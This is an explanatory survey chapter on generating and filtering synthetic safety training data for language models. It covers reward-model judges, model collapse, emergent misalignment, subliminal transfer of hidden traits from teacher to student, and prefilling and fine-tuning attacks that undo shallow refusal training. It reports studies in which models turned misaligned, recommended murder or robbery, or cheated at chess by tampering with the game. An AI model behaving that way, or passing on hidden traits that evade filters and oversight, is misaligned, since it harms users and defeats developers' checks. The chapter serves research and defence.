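A model judge with a written rubric can check things that a guard doesn't, such as whether a refusal offers the user an alternative. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score replies from 0 to 10, using 4,000 replies that people had scored. Whole-number scores often left several replies tied, so they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a probability of 10% to a score of 8, 70% to 9 and 20% to 10, the reply scores 9.1.

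This raised the judge's accuracy at recognising the better of two replies from 66.9% to 84.6%, and further training on its own scores raised it to 86.3%. The final judge was right on 87.0% of safety comparisons but only 53.7% of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score about 50%. Training on its own scores improved its judgement of reasoning and left its accuracy on safety unchanged. A judge with high average accuracy can therefore still be unable to assess a particular kind of reply.

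With a reward model, the developer usually keeps the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. The score only ranks the replies, so if all of them are unsafe, the one kept is unsafe too. Sampling more replies helps, but it also increases the chance that the reward model mistakenly gives a bad reply the highest score. Yasunaga and colleagues sampled 200 replies per prompt, and the quality of the highest-scoring reply was still rising at 200. When all 200 came from the newest version of the student, training reinforced invented facts, a problem they solved by including replies from earlier versions.

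The teacher can also judge replies. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model rank pairs of its own replies. The student did better on chat tests with these rankings than with rankings from an outside reward model or a GPT-4-level model. The study didn't test safety, where a teacher that misses a harm when writing a reply may also miss it when judging one.

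Developers remove near-duplicates by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and deleting texts whose embeddings are too close. In safety data, this can delete prompts the student needs, because a question about buying yeast and one about buying a drug may differ by a single word. The filter should therefore compare only prompts with the same label. The filter also tends to miss replies that start the same way but discuss different subjects.

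Clustering is a gentler way to reduce repetition. Yasunaga and colleagues sorted 100 million model-written prompts into a million clusters by meaning, then drew one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters. This kept common requests, such as planning a trip to Seattle, from crowding out long or specialised ones. The student's scores averaged 7.89, compared with 7.79 when it was trained on randomly chosen prompts.

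### Why a few bad examples can matter

Training a student on 300 unsafe replies might cause problems beyond the particular faults in those replies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow flaw in training data can change a model's behaviour much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then sometimes spoke of harming people or taking over the world in reply to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such replies was 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

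Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Acting more like a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that appears when it processes text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

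They also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The internal pattern became more active at 5%, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also the most likely to get past a filter.

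The 4.3% left in the worked example is just below the 5% at which that warning sign appeared. That doesn't make 5% a safe limit, because the figure comes from one model and two kinds of error, and deliberate poisoning has worked with much smaller shares. The 300 unsafe replies would probably be of many kinds, though, and mixed with thousands of refusals, so they would push the student less consistently in one direction.

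Ouyang, Arman T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also looked for a threshold by training GPT-4o on mixtures with 10% to 90% correct answers, but their results don't settle the matter. They report in one place that 10% to 25% of bad data had an insignificant effect on moral alignment, and in another that it increased dangerous and misaligned replies tenfold.

The student's size may also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. The result is somewhat reassuring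 for students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

Harmless training data can also lead to misaligned answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports on models trained to express odd but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on scatological ones, 4.5% were. These rates are similar to some that other researchers got from deliberately bad data, but a filter for harm isn't designed to reject either dataset.

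Later training on good data can repair much of the damage done by bad data. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of correct code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Mixing good and bad data from the start seems to be less effective. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated conversations to bad advice reduced misalignment only slightly. A developer who can check only part of the data carefully should probably check the part that the student sees last, as Wang and colleagues also recommend.

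### Replies that are too alike

A reply can be safe and correct but add little to the data because thousands of others are nearly the same. If every refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce those words, and the easiest rule to learn may be to produce them whenever a prompt contains an alarming word. The student would then refuse harmless questions too, and its refusals would rarely offer anything useful.

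A small amount of repetitive data can affect much of what a model writes. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, lighthouse and clockmaker. These words are uncommon in published books and pretraining data. They occur in preference data that all four models' developers probably used, though such stories are a small minority even there. Preference training apparently made a rare pattern in a small dataset common in the models' output, and it could do the same with a stock phrase in safety data.

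One way to measure variety is Shannon entropy. If the replies fall into types with shares $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If refusals begin with four equally common openings, the entropy of the openings is 2 bits. If one opening accounts for 97% of refusals and three others for 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of openings, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. The same formula works for topics or sentence structures, but it only detects repetition in the features the developer chooses to count. Nonsense can also have high entropy, so the developer needs a measure of quality too.

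Another way to check for repetition is to compare embeddings, though the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each had its own way of answering.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper used replies to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same question look similar. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the models are converging.

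Human writing is a fairer comparison. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories that people had written on an internet forum, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Using several teachers may therefore not provide variety on its own.

It is less clear how to reduce repetition. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that more random sampling, or telling the model what to avoid, barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made replies more varied by their measure. Both findings could be right, since a metaphor may be easier to change than a plot. Another option is to change the source of the prompts. Yin and colleagues gave their model a different invented person for each question. With the same method of writing and ranking replies, these questions produced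 a better student model than an existing prompt collection did.

### What happens over many rounds

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on model-written data. The repeated emojis and farewells of Zhang's Llama 3-8B are a different problem, because they came from visible faults in one batch. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a late stage, in which the output no longer resembles the original data and often has little variety.

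The main cause is chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die rolled ten times without landing on 2. A new die weighted to match those rolls can never produce a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way. There is a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers will be missing after ten rolls, so losses begin quickly when the sample is small. Models also add errors when they are too small to represent the data or training fails to find the best parameters.

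Shumailov and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less well and wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

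Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that real developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose with every round when each new dataset replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they added each new dataset to the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment didn't test human writing.

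They also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. Each round has $T$ data points, and their labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model learns from real labels, and later models learn from labels that an earlier model has produced, with fresh noise added. If the new data replace the old, earlier work had shown that the expected test error after $n$ rounds is

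$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n$$

If the data accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

With 10 inputs, 111 data points per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten rounds, the error is 1.0 if each round's data replace the earlier data, and about 0.155 if the data accumulate. When data accumulate, those from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they are added, so their noise has $1/i$ of its usual effect on the model and $1/i^2$ of its usual effect on the squared error. The sum of the $1/i^2$ terms stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are, which keeps the error below 0.165.

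The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, have equal variance, and stay the same in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to inputs that change between rounds and shows that the contrast holds with probability one, not just on average.

This result depends on keeping the original data. If a developer enlarges the dataset each round but makes it entirely synthetic, the error still grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of $n$.

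### The debate about collapse

Synthetic data can still do harm when the error has a limit, since the limit in the regression is 64% above the first model's error. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that, in its regression model, even a small, constant share of low-quality synthetic data eventually stops additional data from improving the result. This is consistent with the finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone.

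Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight meanings of the term in 28 papers (*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, 2025). In one case, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group counted any increase as collapse, while the other required the error to grow forever. Schaeffer and colleagues think that catastrophic collapse is unlikely while real data remain in use, but that losing rare cases is a real danger.

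More recently, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested which filters help in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They ran ten rounds of self-training with two 7-billion-parameter models and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a check after three rounds would have shown only an improvement. Keeping the 70% of passages that best conveyed their content, as judged by a larger model, prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70% did not.

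A quality filter can also do harm if it removes unusual text. *No Model Required* (2026) cites evidence that filtering for grammatically acceptable sentences can speed up collapse. It also reports that a filter based on text entropy preserved variety, while filters based on the model's own probabilities did not. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that cleaning data, watermarking it and filtering outputs can each prevent collapse in some settings but fail in others.

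The evidence is more favourable when something outside the model checks its output. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), a verified selection of synthetic data can be much better than the full unverified set, and in some settings better than a full human-written dataset. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems but can't check a refusal in the same way, so safety data depends on fallible guards and judges.

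### How much of this applies to a single round

Most safety projects train a student once on a fixed set of replies, so the long decline in these experiments shouldn't occur. One round of synthetic data corresponds to $n = 2$ in the regression. The error doubles if the student learns from synthetic data alone, and rises by 25% if the original data stay in the mix. But these figures can't predict the effect on a language model, which starts with what it learned in pretraining. The regression also counts any departure from the original data as error, while safety training is meant to change the model's behaviour.

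A single round can still lose rare cases. If a teacher gives a certain kind of good reply once in 10,000 times, a sample of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing none. The filters may also remove the few that do appear. In the crisis-line problem, the data could cover the United States well but omit a small country entirely. Sampling more replies would be inefficient, so it would be better to write prompts for the missing countries and count the replies that survive each filter.

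Methods that repeat the cycle, such as ISARA and Self-MOA, are more exposed to this problem. Yasunaga and colleagues guarded against it by restarting from the original pretrained model in every round. They trained it on their initial 5,000 human-labelled examples and the synthetic data from all rounds so far, and used new prompts each time. Their student model kept improving for ten rounds, although they measured general helpfulness and accuracy and left a closer study of safety for later.

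## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Guard models and judges check the text of a reply for visible faults. But a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text in which filters find no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. It is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same parameters. This is awkward for safety data, because the most suitable teacher for a student is often its own base model.

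### Owls in the number lists

Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time. They then had it continue lists of numbers and kept only the replies made of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They trained the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction about owls, on 10,000 of these replies.

Before training, the student model named the owl in 12% of its answers to 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. After training, it did so in more than 60%. Results were similar for four other animals and five trees. Students showed no comparable shift when they trained on lists from a copy without any such instruction or from a teacher that preferred a different animal, so practice with numbers can't explain the change.

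The effect also appeared with Python code. A filter removed any code that contained the animal's name, and GPT-4.1 then looked for subtler references and rejected less than 1% of the samples.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 with emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It wrote number lists, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. The student then gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The rate was below 1% for students of aligned teachers.

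In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues discarded every wrong answer and any reasoning that a judge found even slightly suspect, which removed 56% of the total. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder, again compared with less than 1% for the controls.

These rates probably overstate what a user would see. Cloud and colleagues added a line to each test question that made it resemble the training prompts, and they report that this strengthened the effect. But the answers were far worse than anything in the training data, so the main result stands.

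GPT-4.1 nano showed no new preference when it received the same lists in its prompt without training on them, which suggests that the filters hadn't missed clues in the lists. Much of the signal seems to lie in the order of the numbers, because shuffling them greatly weakened the transfer.

### Why imitation carries more than its content

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any neural network. The theorem is easiest to follow when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

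Let teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, for instance a loss that falls as the model favours owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$$

This step slightly changes the teacher's outputs on every other input $x$ too, by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$. Here $J(x)$ is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter does. The student now takes a training step towards the teacher's outputs on these unrelated inputs. To a first approximation, it moves in the direction

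$$\Delta_S = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T\right]$$

The product of the two directions measures how far they agree:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't go against the teacher's. Unless the product is zero, a small enough step also lowers the student's owl loss, even though the student's training data contains nothing about owls.

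Suppose a toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0. Its preference for owls is $a + 2b$ and its output on a number task is $a$. Training the teacher on owls moves $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.2, which gives it an owl preference of 0.5 and a number output of 0.1. The student trains only to match the number output. This moves its $a$ to 0.1 and leaves its $b$ at 0, so it ends up with an owl preference of 0.1. If the number task had instead used a third parameter that did not affect the owl preference, the student's owl preference would have stayed at 0.

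The theorem requires identical starting parameters, a single small step for each model, and a student that learns from the teacher's full outputs. It guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. Real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. The teacher in the main owl experiment was only given an instruction, not trained, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that experiment. However, Cloud and colleagues got the same effect from teachers that had learned the preference through training.

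If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to owls. The student's step mostly reduces those differences, and the small change from the owl training has little effect on it.

The version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 extends the condition to models that have first learned to behave alike. The evidence comes from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave each network some extra, meaningless outputs and trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's starting parameters learned to recognise digits well, although its training included no images of digits. A student with different starting parameters did not. If it was first trained to match the untrained teacher's extra outputs, it learned part of the skill, reaching up to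 about 37% accuracy in a version with three extra outputs, compared with about 10% for guessing. The extension matters in practice because developers often build small models by training them to imitate large ones.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a trait passes to the student when the teacher has only received an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the number lists the teacher writes. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

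This accounts for two puzzles. In the Qwen model tested, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on its stated preferences, and students didn't acquire preferences for those animals. Models also represent the same animal in different ways, so a vector from one model has little effect in another. The explanation is incomplete, though, because cancelling the learned vector in the student removed only somewhat more than half of the behaviour.

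### The dispute over adapters

Most experiments on open models leave the original parameters frozen and train a small adapter beside them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A matrix of parameters $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the trained matrices and $\alpha$ scales their effect. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the original matrix.

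In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer of hidden traits depends on LoRA fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists using LoRA adapters of many ranks. The model's preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and its preference for eagles at rank 64, and each was weaker at lower and higher ranks. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

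The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student trained on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of certain settings. But its dependence on the prompt isn't very reassuring, because a test under one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine the strongest results, which Cloud and colleagues got through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

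Later work has overturned much of the challenge. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer declined steadily as rank increased, instead of rising and then falling. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

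The number of different lists mattered more than the amount of training. For high-rank adapters, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps the student predict every list, whereas memorising the lists gets harder with each new one. Penalties that limit how far the student moves from its starting point also strengthened the transfer, though a cautious developer would expect them to weaken it. The reported results use the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so they are a better guide to how strong the effect can become than to its usual strength.

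In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small open model. An adapter therefore isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much easier to produce.

### Transfer to related traits

Testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss part of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how training changed the log-probability of all 30 answers in the student. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, and a closely related answer did in 508. For example, when the teacher favoured vermilion, the student's log-probability rose by 0.16 for vermilion and by 10.89 for red.

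This suggests another reading of the June results. Nief and colleagues counted only answers that contained the exact target word, and they mention that students of teachers that favoured wolves often named the wolverine. When a preference for an animal seemed not to transfer, the student may have gained a stronger preference for a neighbouring animal instead. Zhao and Zhong can't confirm this for other ranks because they used only rank-8 adapters. All their students also shared the teacher's starting parameters.

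If harmful traits pass from teacher to student as colours do, a teacher with a mild fault could produce a student whose fault is more frequent and more serious. We can't tell from the colour experiments whether they do. Most of the evidence on open models concerns favourite animals and similar preferences, while the best-known result on misalignment comes from a closed service.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started to fill this gap. They steered a Qwen model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then had it write number lists. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In both cases, the student learned from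 the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, which hold more information than the text alone. Ordinary text was enough to pass on a simpler skill, counting letters. A student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

### Close fit and hidden transfer

Replies from the student's own base model tend to preserve its abilities best, but researchers most often find hidden transfer when the teacher and student share a base. How much this matters depends on how much the teacher differs from the student. An exact copy with the same prompt has no trait that the student lacks, and $\Delta_T$ in the theorem would be zero. Results from students trained on an uninstructed copy's numbers support this.

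In context distillation, the teacher differs from the student only in the instruction in its prompt, so any hidden traits the student picks up should come from that instruction. A good constitution might also influence the student on topics outside the training data, which would be welcome. An instruction simply to refuse, like ThinkSafe's, might instead make the student more likely to refuse in general, so it would be sensible to check for over-refusal on topics the data don't cover.

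A teacher that shares the student's base model but was trained differently is more worrying. Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and MATRIX all use such teachers, which have had no safety training. Cloud and colleagues warn about teachers that have learned to cheat on their training tasks, since a student trained on their reasoning could learn to cheat too, even if the reasoning looks harmless.

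Training a student on its own replies doesn't remove the risk if another model chooses among them, so that model needs the same scrutiny as a teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden trait can reach a student through the judge's scores, even when the student trains only on its own output. Selecting preference pairs can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues picked the pairs in an existing dataset whose chosen replies became relatively more likely when a model was told to love owls. Students trained on those pairs with DPO came to prefer owls, even though no teacher had written anything for them.

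### A larger model from the same family

Models in the same family don't necessarily start from the same parameters. Models of different sizes can't, because their matrices have different dimensions. When Cloud and colleagues paired four OpenAI models, preferences didn't reliably transfer between GPT-4.1 and either GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1 nano. They did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said started from the same parameters.

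Tang and colleagues measured how much each kind of difference matters. They trained many Pythia students on number lists and counted those that favoured the target animal more than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, pretraining data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
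| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |

A difference in size greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. But when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which the student could learn from even though the text mentioned no animals. Transfer also depended on direction, with Pythia-160M passing its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquiring little from any of them.

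That last result is encouraging for using a large model to teach a small one, though it comes from a single tiny student. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) also found much weaker transfer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a separately pretrained 8-billion-parameter one than to a student with the same base model as the teacher.

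Number lists also differ from safety data, which consist of ordinary language. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that prefers the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove every reference to the country. The preference can still pass between unrelated models. Follow-up work attributes this to faint clues in the wording, which people and model judges can often find. Using a larger model with separate parameters therefore gives some protection against signals that only a closely related model can pick up, but its replies still need careful reading.

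### Precautions

The most direct precaution is to vet the teacher before it writes anything, and to test it under several system prompts. Behavioural tests may still miss a trait that the teacher could pass on. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down chains of ten students, each trained on its predecessor's number lists. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 55.6% in the first students to 21.1% in the last. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls, but a probe of their internal activity still detected the preference on every question.

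A developer can also follow the design of the original experiment by training one small student on the teacher's replies and another on replies to the same prompts from an ordinary copy of the model. If the students differ on subjects that the data don't mention, the teacher's replies have passed on something hidden. The comparison should cover a wide range of behaviour, since the trait that grows most in the student may not be one the teacher has. It should also use the planned training method and amount of data, because both affect the transfer.

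Rewriting the data is a weak defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing. Feng and colleagues found that general penalties on the student's movement may even backfire, but a penalty aimed at one trait can work. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) limited how far the student could move along the internal direction for malicious behaviour. This cut the rate of malicious replies from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task.

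That method requires the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find and block an unknown trait, though its tests cover only Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 adapters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that acquired traits can be read from a student's adapter without the training data. These tools are new, and relying on them alone would be unwise.

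Cloud and colleagues also recommend tracking where models and data come from. For each reply, a developer could record the model and version that wrote it, the prompt used, and the model that judged it. If a teacher later turns out to have a fault, the developer will know which students to retest.

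## Training the student on the data

After filtering the data, the developer chooses how to train the student on it. SFT and preference training (usually DPO) use finished replies. In on-policy distillation, the student writes each reply during training, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in the reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

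| | SFT | Preference training | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Teacher, beforehand | Student or other models, beforehand | Student, during training |
| What the developer needs | Text only | Ranked pairs of replies | The teacher's token probabilities |
| Main extra cost | None | A second reply to each prompt, a judge, and a reference copy of the student | Running both models throughout training |

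SFT is often the only one of these methods that works when the teacher is another company's model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, chose SFT because their teacher was o1-mini, and OpenAI doesn't reveal its token probabilities. On-policy distillation gives the student much more information about each reply, but the developer can't inspect or filter the replies before training begins, because they don't exist yet.

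### Why the first few words matter

The first few tokens of a model's reply to a harmful request usually determine whether it refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 330 harmful requests. It began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced this version to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%.

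This offers training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the student begins with "Sure" only once in 1,000 tries, but then goes on to give the harmful answer 90% of the time. The harmful reply has a probability of 0.0009, which looks safe. An attacker who can write the opening of the reply, as users of open models can, raises that to 0.9.

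Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies in the ordinary test, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1%. With 40 tokens, it was 57.0%. The chat model and its base model also differed much more in their probabilities for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Ordinary training data does little to correct this, because people don't write replies that start to explain how to commit a crime and then refuse. Model-written data probably lacks such replies too, since a guard model will tend to reject any reply that starts harmfully. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

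Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the student on the refusal as usual. Otherwise they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal, so a bomb recipe might break off in the middle of a step. The success rate of attacks that supplied five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. An automated search for text that makes the model comply succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model lost only about two points on a test of general helpfulness.

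Shallow safety training is also easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. Penalizing large changes in token probabilities, much more heavily for the first five tokens, kept the rate to 4.6% after the full attack, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

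Preference training can also affect tokens well past the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains with DPO in stages and measures how strongly the student suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO over the whole reply, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models can detect harm late in a reply even when they don't act on it. The method takes the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserts them in the middle of a reply, and reads the model's internal activity at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart there than at the reply's own last token, and they became easier to tell apart as the reply got longer.

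### How OPSA works

SFT sums the loss over all tokens, weighting each equally. One of Llama-2's refusals was 325 tokens long, so its first five tokens would supply only five of the 325 terms in that sum. They have more influence than their number alone would give them, because the student adjusts most where its predictions are worst. Even so, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (May 2026) found that a student trained by ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on the student's own refusals, still differed noticeably from its safety-prompted teacher in the opening tokens.

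The paper's alternative, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The teacher receives an instruction that the student doesn't see. For harmful requests, the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless ones, to answer fully. The student writes a reply $y$ to a request $q$, and the loss compares the two models at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{q} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c_q, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

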